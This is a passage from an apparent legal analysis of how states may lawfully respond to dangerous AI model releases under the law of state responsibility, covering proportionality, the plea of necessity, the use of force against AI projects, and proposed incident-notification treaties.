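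The diversion was disproportionate because of the kind of right it affected, so the Court did not need to calculate either side's losses. An injured state would face a similar objection if it answered an AI release by cutting an undersea cable on which the home state and its neighbours all depended.

The Court found the diversion disproportionate, so it did not decide whether it was also unlawful for being irreversible. Czechoslovakia could physically have returned the water to the old riverbed, but the diversion was still operating decades later. A measure that could be reversed at first can therefore become permanent once a state has built infrastructure that depends on it.

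Governments disagree about whether a state may take a harsher countermeasure because a milder one would not work. According to Dias, the United States, Ireland and Japan have favoured considering what is necessary to induce compliance, while Austria suggested making necessity the test. If it were the test, a home state that values its AI industry highly might face almost unlimited pressure over a fairly small injury. The Commission rejected this approach, and its commentary treats proportionality as a limit even on measures that serve a proper purpose. That is the better reading of Article 51, which refers to the injury and not to how strongly the other government resists.

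A countermeasure can also be harder to justify if the injured state had a less harmful option. The *Archer Daniels Midland* tribunal found Mexico's soft-drinks tax disproportionate because Mexico could have pursued American compliance in ways that did not impair the protection of investors.

### Hypothetical: past injury and possible catastrophe

The figures in the following two cases are invented. In both, a developer has published a model's parameters, and the injured or affected state is considering suspending equal treatment in public contracts, which would cost companies from the developer's home state €2 million a day.

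| | Attack on a waterworks | Feared epidemic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What has happened | 40,000 people lost safe water for nine days | Nobody has used the model to cause harm |
| Loss so far | €90 million | None |
| Possible future loss | Left out of the comparison | €500 billion |
| Estimated chance of that loss within a year | Left out of the comparison | Between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| Loss multiplied by its probability | €90 million, since it has already occurred | Between €5 million and €500 million |
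| Days of suspension that would cost the same | 45 | Between 2.5 and 250 |

Article 51 gives a usable starting point for the waterworks. If the home state is responsible for the whole loss, a suspension of a few weeks looks commensurate with it. The injured state must end the 45-day suspension early, even on day ten, if the home state has met all its obligations by then, and it might justify a longer suspension if the home state's failure was especially grave. The *Air Services* tribunal accepted that any judgement of proportionality could only be approximate.

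There is no comparable figure for the epidemic. Article 51 refers to injury "suffered", and the affected state has suffered no material loss, which suggests that no suspension would be proportionate. If the state counted the whole €500 billion because the harm would be irreversible, it could continue the suspension for 250,000 days, or almost 685 years. Multiplying the loss by its probability avoids both extremes, but the permitted length then varies a hundredfold depending on the probability estimate, and experts may have no data to show which estimate is right. Neither Article 51 nor its commentary provides for such a calculation.

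The affected state could try to rely on the other factors in Article 51. If the home state had breached a duty to assess the model, the size of the danger might make that breach graver, and exposure to the danger might itself count as an injury. This could justify pressure for the missing tests or for help with disease surveillance, but it would not let the state respond as if an epidemic had already happened. To act on the danger itself, the state would have to plead necessity and show that the peril was grave and imminent.

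## The plea of necessity, when there is no prior wrong

A government that fears an epidemic from a published model, or an attack from one due out in ten days, may have strong evidence of danger but no wrong to respond to. Its main remaining excuse for breaking an obligation is necessity, under Article 25 of the Articles. A state that pleads necessity argues that the breach was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. It does not have to prove that another state acted unlawfully, or even know who caused the danger. It also does not have to make a formal demand, give notice or offer to negotiate, because Article 52 requires these steps only for countermeasures.

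Lahmann (2023) gives a hypothetical example in *The Plea of Necessity in Cyber Emergencies*. Malicious software is disrupting the pressure in a Norwegian gas pipeline, which could burst within hours. Specialists trace the commands to a server near Moscow but cannot tell who owns it. Norway has no basis for a countermeasure, because it cannot show that Russia carried out the attack or neglected to stop it. If Norway disabled the server, it might still be able to plead necessity.

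Unlike a countermeasure, necessity can excuse a breach of the rights of an innocent state, such as a third country whose data centre runs the harmful model.

Because the plea needs no prior wrong, its other conditions are strict. The state must show that:

1. an essential interest was at stake;
2. a grave and imminent peril threatened it;
3. the breach was the only way to protect it;
4. the breach did not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which it owed the obligation, or of the international community;
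5. it had not itself contributed to the situation.

The obligation must also allow the plea of necessity. Humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict, is already designed for emergencies, and according to ICRC's *necessity defence*, it allows the plea only where it explicitly says so.

In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*, the International Court of Justice accepted that customary law allows a plea of necessity, but only in exceptional cases. The Court added that the state pleading necessity is not the sole judge of whether it has met the conditions.

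### A grave and imminent peril to an essential interest

The International Law Commission at first debated whether a plea of necessity should require a threat to the state's existence. Lahmann finds that later practice is much broader and covers the safety of civilians, the environment and, increasingly, critical infrastructure. Suppose the evidence in the announced case shows that the model would help unskilled attackers disable waterworks. The water supply is clearly an essential interest, but the sales that local AI companies expect to lose to the new model are not.

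Imminence is much harder to prove. Hungary argued that the Danube dams would damage the riverside wells that supplied two-thirds of Budapest's water, and called this a "state of ecological necessity". The Court accepted that Hungary's environmental concerns related to an essential interest. But it held that an imminent peril is immediate or close at hand, and that a mere possibility of harm is not enough. It added that a peril far in the future can be imminent if the state can show at the relevant time that it is certain and inevitable. Hungary could not show this in 1989 because the scientific evidence was still uncertain.

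In the announced case, the release is close and almost certain, but the harm occurs only if somebody obtains the model, decides to attack, and succeeds. The affected state would need evidence about those events as well as about the model. Tests showing that the model can defeat a control system used in most of the country's waterworks would help, and so would intercepted messages in which a criminal group planned to use the model. A general forecast that someone will eventually misuse the model would probably fail for the same reason Hungary's studies did.

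The affected state could argue that imminence should depend on when the last chance to prevent the harm passes. Nobody can recall the copies after an open-weight release, so the tenth day may be the last on which prevention is possible, even if the first attack comes a year later. The Court's remark about distant perils partly supports this argument, because it means a year's delay does not rule out the plea. But the remark applies only to harm that is certain, and the state would still need evidence of that certainty even if it could not wait for better evidence before acting.

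According to the Commission's commentary, some uncertainty about the future does not necessarily defeat the plea if the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly established the peril. That helps a government that relied on careful tests that later proved wrong. It would not help in the epidemic example, where the estimated chance of catastrophe within a year was at most 1 in 1,000.

### The only way

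Most pleas of necessity have failed because the state had another option. Under the commentary, a state cannot plead necessity if it had other lawful means, even if they were more costly or less convenient. Lahmann recalls that Crawford summed up the test as "'only' means 'only'". In Hungary's case, the Court noted that Budapest could have treated river water for drinking, although that would have cost more. International courts also rejected Guinea's claim that it had to extend its customs laws far out to sea to protect its tax revenue, and Israel's claim that it had to build its barrier in the West Bank along the chosen route.

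Lahmann discusses criticism from Federica Paddeu and Michael Waibel, who think tribunals have applied the test too harshly. A government in an economic crisis usually needs several measures at once, so no single measure can be the only way. Judges also know how the crisis ended and can easily find an alternative in hindsight. Lahmann thinks the first criticism matters less for cyber incidents, which usually have one identifiable source, but agrees that a tribunal should judge the state on what it could reasonably have known.

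In the announced case, the affected state has many alternatives on the first day. It can send its evidence to the home state, ask the developer to postpone the release, or disconnect the control systems at its waterworks from the internet. A breach on that day would almost certainly fail the test.

The measure must also be capable of protecting the interest. Suspending a trade agreement would not stop anyone from downloading the model, and a request to the home state might achieve as much as the suspension. Blocking downloads within the affected state would not protect its waterworks from attackers abroad. Disabling the developer's files before publication would be the most likely to work, but it is also the most intrusive measure and would fail if the developer had a backup elsewhere.

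Article 25 does not mention warning or negotiation, but both matter to whether a breach was the only way to avert the danger. Lahmann argues that before doing anything intrusive, a state should normally notify the state where the danger originates, unless notice would be futile or counterproductive. A UN expert group recommended such notification for cyber incidents in 2021, although not specifically as a condition of necessity. In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*, the Court noted that ongoing negotiations might have led to changes in the project without Hungary having to abandon it.

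The outcome is less clear if the affected state had a chance to warn the home state and missed it. Suppose its officials received the test results on the first day, told nobody, and disabled the developer's files on the ninth. If the home state could still have stopped the release on the ninth day, the breach was not the only way. If it was too late for that, the breach may have been the only way left, because the test looks at the options when the state acts. The earlier silence would then count under the rule on contribution. A government therefore could not safely wait for its other options to run out and then plead necessity.

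A credible fear that the developer would publish early could excuse a state for not contacting the developer. The state would still need to warn the developer's home state in confidence, unless there was evidence that the home state would pass the warning on to the developer or refuse to act.

Lahmann suggests that governments prepare a plan that moves from mild measures to intrusive ones. A state that followed such a plan would get the benefit of the doubt, even if later analysis showed that a milder step would have been enough. This seems a fair way to reduce hindsight bias as long as the plan is reasonable, but a state whose plan went straight from a phone call to sabotage would not deserve the benefit of the doubt.

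The hosted attack on hospitals comes closer to meeting the test. In the earlier timetable, the affected state identified the model after 10 hours but waited until hour 21 to block it, because the home state had not yet committed a wrong. If patients were in danger, the state might have blocked it at hour 11 and pleaded necessity. It would then have to show that the developer would not close the account in time and that the hospitals could not safely disconnect their computers.

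### Harm to others and the state's own contribution

The fourth condition protects the state whose rights are breached. According to the commentary, the acting state's interest must outweigh all other considerations on a reasonable assessment, not just in that state's own opinion. A three-week delay to one model would cost the developer money but would not seriously impair an essential interest of the United States. Shutting down a data centre that also served banks and emergency services might. The home state may claim that leadership in AI is an essential interest. A tribunal should be sceptical of that claim if the measure delays one product, but less so if it cripples the industry.

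The fifth condition prevents a state from relying on an emergency that it helped create. Hungary had signed the 1977 treaty knowing the project's main features. It asked to slow the work in 1983 and agreed to speed it up in February 1989, then suspended its part three months later. The Court found that Hungary had helped bring about the situation, so its plea would have failed even if it had proved a state of necessity. According to the commentary, a state's contribution must be substantial, not just "incidental or peripheral".

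Poor security at home could be such a contribution. According to the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a state's mere failure to protect its own computer systems does not bar the plea. Lahmann finds the reasoning unclear and argues that complete negligence should bar the plea if it helped to cause the peril. As early as 2004, the UN General Assembly passed a resolution urging states to protect critical information systems and prepare for attacks on them. Lahmann would also take account of each country's resources and might require fault, so that poor countries are not legally disadvantaged because they cannot afford the best protection.

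Lahmann's version is preferable for AI releases, because otherwise a government could underfund the security of its waterworks and then break into a foreign company's servers to protect the waterworks. But no country can defend against every capability of an unreleased model. If the affected state had installed the usual updates and the model exploited a weakness that nobody knew about, the state did not meaningfully contribute to the peril.

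### The Torrey Canyon

The best-known act associated with environmental necessity is Britain's bombing of the *Torrey Canyon* in 1967. The Liberian oil tanker ran aground off Cornwall, outside British territorial waters, on 18 March and began to leak crude oil. Britain tried to disperse the oil, and salvors tried to refloat the ship. After these attempts failed and the ship broke apart, British aircraft bombed it from 28 March to burn the remaining oil.

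The Commission treated the incident as support for Article 25, because the danger was extreme, Britain had tried other means first, and no state protested. Sloane, in *On the Use and Abuse of Necessity* (2012), objects that Britain gave no legal argument for the bombing, necessity or otherwise. Other governments may have stayed silent only because they sympathised. States soon negotiated a treaty on such accidents, which Sloane takes to mean that they did not want each coastal state to decide future cases for itself.

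Sloane is right that the incident is weak evidence of a general rule, but it shows what a convincing emergency looks like. The oil was already leaking, its source was obvious, and Britain spent ten days on less drastic measures. In the announced case, the affected state also has ten days, but the harm has not begun, and those who control the release can still cancel it. The *Torrey Canyon* was also a wreck that its crew had abandoned, so its bombing is no precedent for attacking a working data centre in another country.

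### Compensation

Article 27 leaves open whether a state that successfully pleads necessity must compensate for any material loss its act caused. The International Court of Justice noted that Hungary had acknowledged a duty to compensate its partner even if its plea succeeded. Under Article 27, a state must also comply with the obligation again once the necessity has passed.

Article 27 does not itself create a duty to pay, and tribunals have disagreed about whether one exists. Argentina pleaded necessity against foreign investors after its economic collapse in 2001. The tribunal in *CMS* (2005) rejected the plea and added that even a successful one would not have removed the duty to compensate. The tribunal in *LG&E* (2006) accepted the plea for about 17 months and held that the investors had to bear their losses from that period.

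There is a strong case for compensation after an AI emergency, because the home state may have done nothing wrong. Suppose the affected state disables a developer's servers for three weeks, at a cost of €40 million, and experts later find that the model was harmless. The plea of necessity could still succeed if the evidence at the time clearly established the peril. But the affected state would have protected its own population at another country's expense, so it should bear the cost. The prospect of such a large bill would also discourage a government from acting on weak evidence, though a poor country might hesitate to act in a real emergency if it could not afford to pay.

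### National positions and the risk of abuse

CCDCOE's *Plea of necessity* collects the positions of eight governments on necessity and cyber operations. None of them discusses the release of an AI model.

| Government | Position on necessity |
| --- | --- |
| Czech Republic (2024) | The available evidence must clearly establish the peril, but the damage need not be physical |
| France (2019) | Does not rule out the plea against a cyberattack that falls short of an armed attack, but the response must remain peaceful |
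| Germany (2021) | A state may act before it knows the origin of the threat, but should try to find out |
| Japan (2021) | A state may plead necessity if it meets the conditions in Article 25 |
| Netherlands (2019) | Electricity, water and banking are essential interests, and the threatened damage must be imminent and objectively verifiable |
| Norway (2021) | A state may, under certain conditions, disrupt a hostile operation that uses a third country's infrastructure |
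| Sweden (2022) | The plea will only rarely be available |
| Switzerland (2021) | The narrow exceptions in the law of state responsibility may also apply to cyber operations |

Germany regards protecting citizens from serious physical harm as an essential interest, whether or not the target is critical infrastructure. It also proposes that the more important an interest is to the state's basic functioning, the less grave the peril needs to be. This would help an affected state whose whole water supply was at risk. The Netherlands says mere inconvenience is not enough, but severe shocks to financial markets could be. The eight governments do not include the United States or China, where many of the largest AI developers are based.

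The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* also accepts necessity as a basis for responding to cyber emergencies. The German lawyer Christian Schaller criticised its approach in a 2017 article, warning that such a broad and uncertain exception is open to abuse and that states would do better to develop special emergency rules for cyberspace. The Manual's wording illustrates the concern because it reads more like a permission than the Commission's does. The Commission wrote that a state may not plead necessity unless it meets the conditions, while the Manual states that a state may act if it meets similar conditions.

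Sloane doubts that Article 25 reflected customary law when the Commission adopted it in 2001. The Court had cited the Commission's draft as its only authority in 1997, and the Commission then cited the Court. Most of the older precedents concerned threats to a state's existence, and Sloane found no tribunal that had upheld the plea before the Argentine cases. Article 25's term "essential interest" covers far more than survival. If the plea were limited to threats to a state's existence, an engineered epidemic might qualify, but an attack on one city's waterworks would not.

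The positions in the table weaken this criticism, since all eight are more recent than Sloane's article and several treat Article 25 as existing law. But eight governments are a small sample, and they were discussing cyber operations rather than trade or aviation.

Sloane's warning about abuse remains persuasive, because national courts can control claims of necessity but most international disputes never reach a judge. Necessity may also give a state "two bites at the apple", because the state can rely first on a treaty's emergency clause and then on the general plea. A government that failed to justify blocking a foreign model under a trade agreement's security exception might then plead necessity on the same facts. A tribunal could prevent this by treating the agreement's exception as the parties' complete rule for such emergencies.

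Small states may also need technical help. Lahmann concludes that the United States could not disable the server near Moscow on Norway's behalf, because only the state in peril may plead necessity. It is less certain whether the United States could lawfully supply Norway with the software. Under Article 16, a state is responsible for assisting another only if the assisted act is wrongful, so the answer depends on whether necessity makes the act lawful or merely excuses the state that commits it.

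Lahmann thinks the text of the Articles favours the first reading, which would permit assistance. The Court's language in 1997 suggests the opposite. The Court said that necessity would have spared Hungary from incurring responsibility, but would not have meant that Hungary had complied with the treaty. An ally should therefore be more cautious about supplying tools for an intrusion than about helping the affected state to secure its own waterworks.

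### Force, self-defence and threats of sabotage

None of these excuses permits an affected state to attack a developer's data centre with missiles. Countermeasures may not involve force. Under Article 26, necessity cannot excuse a breach of a peremptory norm, meaning a rule from which no state may depart, and the ban on aggression is one. The UN Charter also bans force in general, and its only two clear exceptions are self-defence and authorisation by the Security Council, which the United States and China can each veto. Some lawyers have nonetheless argued that necessity could cover smaller uses of force.

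Self-defence under Article 51 of the Charter requires an armed attack. A private company's release of a model is not one, even if criminals later use the model to cause deaths. A state's own use of a model to carry out an attack could qualify if the effects were comparable to those of bombs.

Some governments also claim a right to act just before an armed attack. They often cite the *Caroline* incident of 1837, when British forces crossed the Niagara River into the United States and destroyed a ship supplying Canadian rebels. US Secretary of State Daniel Webster replied that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". A release ten days away would fail that test even if it counted as an armed attack.

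In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a way to deter dangerous AI projects that would go well beyond these limits. They argue that a state racing to build superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) would endanger its rivals whether it kept control of the system or lost it. Rivals could therefore threaten to sabotage the project, by means ranging from covert cyber operations to physical attacks. They call the result "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and claim that it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

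Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* separates the prediction that states will behave this way from the recommendation that they should. For the prediction to come true, China would have to expect an American superintelligence to disempower it and respond with sabotage that delayed American development by at least six months, and the United States would have to back down. Delaney gives these steps probabilities of about 70, 60 and 60 per cent, or roughly 25 per cent for all three. The main risk is escalation, since AI infrastructure is closely tied to economic and military power and the target might treat sabotage as the start of a war.

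Even a correct prediction would not make the sabotage lawful. The proposal concerns projects still in development, when nothing has been released and there has usually been no harm. No general treaty forbids a state or its companies from building superintelligence, so a rival would normally have no prior wrong to answer with a countermeasure.

Physical attacks would be the clearest violation of the ban on the use of force. In 1981 Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor, saying it was preventing a future nuclear attack. The Security Council unanimously condemned the bombing as a clear violation of the UN Charter. Governments reacted much less when Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007, but that is weak evidence that the law had changed. A data centre is also harder to identify as a weapon than a reactor suspected of producing bomb material. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* also treats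 a cyber operation that injures people or physically damages property as a use of force, so a state could not avoid the ban by using software to destroy the equipment.

The threat itself may also be unlawful. The Charter prohibits threats of force as well as its use, and the Court held in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that a threat is unlawful if the force threatened would be. A government that announced it would bomb any foreign project above a certain size could break the law without attacking anyone. The announcement could still deter the project, so a strategist and a lawyer may judge the same policy differently.

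Covert cyber sabotage that causes no physical damage is a closer case. Most governments would consider it a breach of the target's sovereignty, and it could also breach the ban on intervention if it coerced the target over a policy the target was free to choose. To plead necessity, the saboteur would have to prove that a disaster was imminent, that negotiation could not work, and that it had not contributed to the peril by racing to build the same technology. On imminence, Delaney notes that there is no clear point at which a project becomes dangerous enough to justify sabotage. The leading AI powers would find it especially hard to show that they had not contributed to the peril.

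The plea of necessity is meant for exceptional emergencies, so it also fits badly with a standing policy of sabotage. A state might conceivably use it to justify one operation against one project when a catastrophe was proven to be imminent, but not a permanent threat against every rival that came close to superintelligence.

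## Procedures agreed before a crisis

Article 52 sets no deadline for answering a demand, and lawyers disagree about how much notice customary law requires, so in an AI emergency two governments would have to argue about timing while the harm continued. States can settle such points in advance by treaty, as they have for oil spills, nuclear accidents and epidemics, where harm also crosses borders quickly.

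### What a treaty can change

Under Article 55 of the Articles, special rules of international law override the general rules on state responsibility where they cover the same point. Two states could therefore agree that six hours' notice is enough, or that neither will take countermeasures over an AI release until experts have examined the evidence.

According to the Commission's commentary, a treaty displaces a general rule on the same subject only if the two conflict or the parties intended the treaty to replace the rule. A vague agreement on AI incidents could lead to the same argument as the WTO agreements, which do not specify whether members may still take trade countermeasures over other wrongs. The drafters should state whether the parties keep their customary right to countermeasures if the agreed procedure fails.

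A treaty can also give the affected state a right to act. If the home state has agreed in advance that its neighbours may block a dangerous model for three days, a three-day block does not breach the treaty. The affected state also does not have to prove that the home state did anything wrong, which is the hardest step in most of the cases discussed so far.

Such a treaty binds only its parties. If the block also cuts off service suppliers from a third country, the affected state may still have to justify it to that country under the ordinary rules. The parties would also need to promise not to challenge the block under their trade agreements, because a WTO panel might not accept the AI treaty as a defence.

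### Oil, radiation, disease and economic pressure

| Agreement | Trigger | Deadline | Emergency exception |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1969 convention on intervention at sea | Grave and imminent danger to a coast from oil after an accident | Consult before acting, with no fixed period | In extreme urgency, the coastal state may act without consulting or giving notice |
| 1986 convention on nuclear accidents | A release of radioactive material that could matter for another state's safety | Notify "forthwith" | None, because notification is already immediate |
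| International Health Regulations (2005) | An event that may be an international public health emergency | Notify within 24 hours of assessing the event | A country may restrict traffic first and explain within 48 hours |
| EU Anti-Coercion Instrument (2023) | A foreign government's economic pressure on the EU or a member state | Several stages, together lasting up to about a year | No way around the requirement that the member states first find coercion |

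Governments adopted the 1969 convention after the *Torrey Canyon* disaster. It lets a coastal state act against a foreign ship on the high seas, whether or not the ship's flag state (the state that registered it) has done anything wrong. The coastal state must normally consult the flag state first, notify the people and companies whose interests it expects to affect, and consider their views. It may also consult an independent expert from a list governments drew up in advance. Even in extreme urgency, it must promptly report what it has done.

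Two other provisions would be useful for AI. The coastal state's response must be proportionate to the damage "actual or threatened", and the state must consider how probable the damage is. Article 51 of the Articles refers only to injury suffered, so it gives little guidance on a feared epidemic. A coastal state that does more than is reasonably necessary must also pay for the damage the excess causes.

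The convention is a poor precedent for operations inside another country, because it applies on the high seas, where no state is sovereign. A government that accepts foreign intervention against a stranded tanker will not readily accept it against a data centre in one of its cities. Governments would be more likely to accept an AI agreement that covered only measures the affected state takes on its own territory.

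The nuclear convention followed the explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government said nothing publicly until 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. The convention requires a state to notify countries that an accident may affect, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, and to describe its time, place and nature. The state must do this even when a private company runs the facility. A similar rule for AI would have given the United States government a reason to make OpenAI report the Medicare intrusion to it promptly. But the convention does not regulate what the affected countries may do in response, and notification of accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary.

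The health regulations define the trigger more carefully. A country must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of an outbreak if its officials judge that the outbreak meets at least two of four criteria: its impact is serious, it is unusual or unexpected, it is likely to spread internationally, and it is likely to lead to restrictions on travel or trade. Officials have 48 hours to assess an urgent report, and the 24-hour limit for notification starts only after that assessment. A country may therefore take up to three days to notify the WHO without breaching the regulations, which would be too slow for software that spreads through hospitals within hours.

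The regulations also show that a duty to notify can hurt the state that complies. South Africa reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus to the WHO on 24 November 2021, and within days many countries had banned travellers from southern Africa. President Cyril Ramaphosa complained that the bans punished South Africa for detecting the variant. If a home state reported a dangerous model, other countries might similarly block its whole AI industry.

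The Anti-Coercion Instrument, an EU regulation rather than a treaty, is much slower. The European Commission normally has up to four months to examine a foreign government's conduct. The Council, where the member states vote, then has eight to ten weeks to decide whether the conduct amounts to coercion. If it does, the Commission may take up to six more months to assess whether to respond. This timetable may suit trade pressure that lasts for years, but it is too slow to help a hospital under attack. The instrument also does not cover unsafe releases, since a government that neglects to supervise a developer is not using trade to force a policy on the EU. It does usefully settle in advance which body makes each decision.

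### Asking a court for an emergency order

An international court can issue an order within a day. On the evening of 2 March 1999, Germany asked the International Court of Justice to stop Arizona from executing Walter LaGrand the next day. About 24 hours later, without a hearing, the Court ordered the United States to take all measures at its disposal to prevent the execution. The State Department forwarded the order to Arizona's governor without comment, while the US solicitor general told the Supreme Court that such orders were not binding. Arizona executed LaGrand that day. In 2001 the Court held for the first time that these orders, called provisional measures, are binding, and that the United States had breached this one.

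Most orders take longer. Ukraine asked for provisional measures against Russia on 26 February 2022, two days after the invasion, and the Court ordered them on 16 March. While a request is pending, the Court's president can ask the parties not to do anything that would defeat a later order, and did so in that case on 1 March. Russia did not comply with the order.

Even in an urgent case, the Court can order provisional measures only if it finds that it appears to have jurisdiction, which depends on consent. Germany could sue the United States because both had accepted a protocol on consular disputes, but the United States withdrew from it in 2005. An AI agreement would need its own clause giving a court or tribunal jurisdiction.

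The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea offers one solution. While two states are setting up an arbitral tribunal, either can ask a permanent tribunal in Hamburg for temporary measures. But the Hamburg tribunal can act only if the states have not agreed on another court within two weeks of the request. That wait would be too long for a model due out in ten days, so an AI clause would need a shorter one.

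### What governments have agreed about AI

The United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents on 25 and 26 September 2026, after a summit in Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), published by ChinaTechNews.com, quotes each side's official text. In both, the two countries agree to establish the channel and a separate dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. The White House calls the technology "super intelligence", President Donald Trump's preferred term, and promises the next exchange "by" November 2026, while China promises it "in" November.

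InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the US-China announcement gave no starting date for the channel and did not specify which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share. Seven weeks later, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. At most, the two governments have undertaken to set up the channel. Nothing they have published obliges either to send an alert, answer one, or delay a countermeasure until the other has replied.

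It is unclear whether the promised exchange took place as a separate meeting. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported on 10 November that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected a summit in Shenzhen to advance the dialogue and the two sides to share ways of testing advanced models before release. When Trump and Xi Jinping met there on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a Chinese state media account. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails", which neither government appears to have confirmed. The two leaders discussed AI, but by 20 November neither side appears to have announced a formal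 session of the dialogue or the opening of the channel.

A larger group of governments issued a joint position on 21 September, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It had the support of 22 leaders from 20 countries at its launch, including the president of the European Commission (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). The leaders urged governments to share reports of serious safety incidents and asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. The statement is not binding and does not specify the thresholds (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it.

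France followed with its own declaration on 9 November. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) cites the September statement as groundwork and refers to the "urgency" of results on incident reporting. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), signatories would strengthen early warning and notification of serious incidents, including cyber incidents and possible losses of control, and study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation. Developers promised to include ways to shut down their models. Bessent and leaders from Britain, Canada and Japan attended the meeting.

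The Paris commitments are voluntary too. The French announcement set no timetable or sanctions, as Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) observed. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the French safety group CeSIA thought the declaration lacked teeth.

Policymakers made a promise in Paris that could even weaken an injured state's case. They promised to clarify who is responsible for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders. A home state could cite this as evidence that governments do not think existing law gives a clear answer. The injured state could reply that the promise may concern the liability of companies, which is separate from a state's duty of due diligence.

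Voluntary texts can still have some legal effect. In its climate opinion, the International Court of Justice treated international standards as relevant to due diligence. If governments repeatedly say that a responsible state shares reports of serious AI incidents, a state that ignores such a report will find it harder to claim that it took reasonable steps. An alert would also prove that the receiving government knew of the danger from the moment it arrived, which is often the hardest fact to establish under *Corfu Channel*.

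### A possible procedure for AI releases

The following procedure is built from the older agreements. It is not a summary of existing law or of any government's proposal, and its time limits are illustrative.

| Part | Proposed rule | Closest model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contact points | Each government keeps one office open day and night, with a direct line to every major developer on its territory | Health regulations and nuclear convention |
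| Trigger | Technical evidence links a model from the home state to serious harm that is spreading, endangers lives or would be hard to undo | The health regulations' four questions |
| Evidence | The affected state sends the times of the attacks, account or model identifiers, samples of malicious code, a list of the systems affected and an estimate of its own certainty | The nuclear convention's list of required facts |
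| Deadline | The home state acknowledges the alert within one hour. Within six, it reports what it has done, disputes the claim with reasons, or asks for specific further evidence | None of the older agreements sets a deadline this short |
| Temporary measures | Without an adequate answer, the affected state may block the named model or accounts on its own territory for up to 72 hours | 1969 convention |
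| Emergency exception | The affected state may block at once if waiting would probably cost lives, but must send the alert at the same time | 1969 convention |
| Review | The affected state explains the block in writing within 48 hours, independent experts report within 14 days, and the state pays for any damage from an excessive measure | Health regulations and 1969 convention |

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says that before two governments can warn each other, each needs a domestic law requiring its AI companies to report serious incidents, and the governments then have to agree on a threshold. This affects the first two rows. Without the domestic law, the official on duty in the home state may know less about the model than the foreign official who is calling.

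The procedure would have saved time in the earlier example of malicious software spreading through hospitals. The affected state identified the model after 10 hours but blocked it only after 21, because it had to wait until the home state was arguably in breach and then make a demand. Under the proposed rules, it would send its evidence at hour 10. The home state would have until hour 16 to answer, and the affected state could then block the model, five hours earlier. Nobody would have to decide whether the home state had broken international law by hour 19. If the home state's contact office got the developer to close the account at hour 12, a block would be unnecessary.

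The two states would negotiate mostly during the 72 hours of the block. The home state could end the block early by closing the accounts. To extend it, the affected state would first have to meet the home state and show that the attacks were continuing. An affected state that needed a stronger measure, such as suspending a trade agreement, would still have to satisfy the ordinary conditions for countermeasures, but the alert could include the demand that Article 52(1)(a) requires.

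The agreement would need a separate rule for a model due out in ten days. The affected state could send its evidence on the first day, and the home state could have 48 hours to respond. If the evidence met an agreed threshold, the home state would have to make the developer wait for up to seven days while independent experts tested the model, so the results would be ready by the end of the ninth day. This rule would also fill the gap in the law on anticipatory measures, because a home state that refused the test would breach a specific duty before anyone had suffered harm. The affected state could then consider a countermeasure to obtain the test.

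A block would achieve much less after an open-weight release, and the contact offices would mainly be useful for passing on the developer's test results.

### Objections

False alarms would be common, because investigators have little evidence in the first hours. Even after analysing its logs, Hugging Face could not tell which model had attacked it. Under a six-hour deadline, a developer might close innocent customers' accounts without time to check them. The time limit on the block reduces the damage. If a block costs the developer €2 million a day, a mistaken one costs at most €6 million before it expires. The affected state should have to pay if it ignored obvious doubts about its evidence, but not whenever the evidence later proves wrong. Otherwise, poor countries would be afraid to use the procedure.

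Governments may also refuse to share what they know. An affected state would reveal to another government which of its hospitals were vulnerable, and some of its evidence might come from spying. The home state would have to reveal its developers' security weaknesses, possibly to a rival. Triolo told VOA that whether the US–China channel lasts would depend on how it protects sensitive information. The nuclear convention lets a state mark information as confidential, and an AI agreement could do the same. It could also limit the evidence shared to what the other side needs to stop the attack. Governments would probably insist on excluding AI weapons, just as they kept notification of nuclear weapons accidents voluntary, and that would leave out some of the most dangerous incidents.

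Alerts also create a difficulty because they record what each government knew. A home state that sends or receives an alert about a dangerous model can no longer claim ignorance. The parties could agree that sending an alert is not an admission of fault, but they should still allow alerts as evidence. Otherwise, the injured state might be unable to prove that the home state had ignored a warning.

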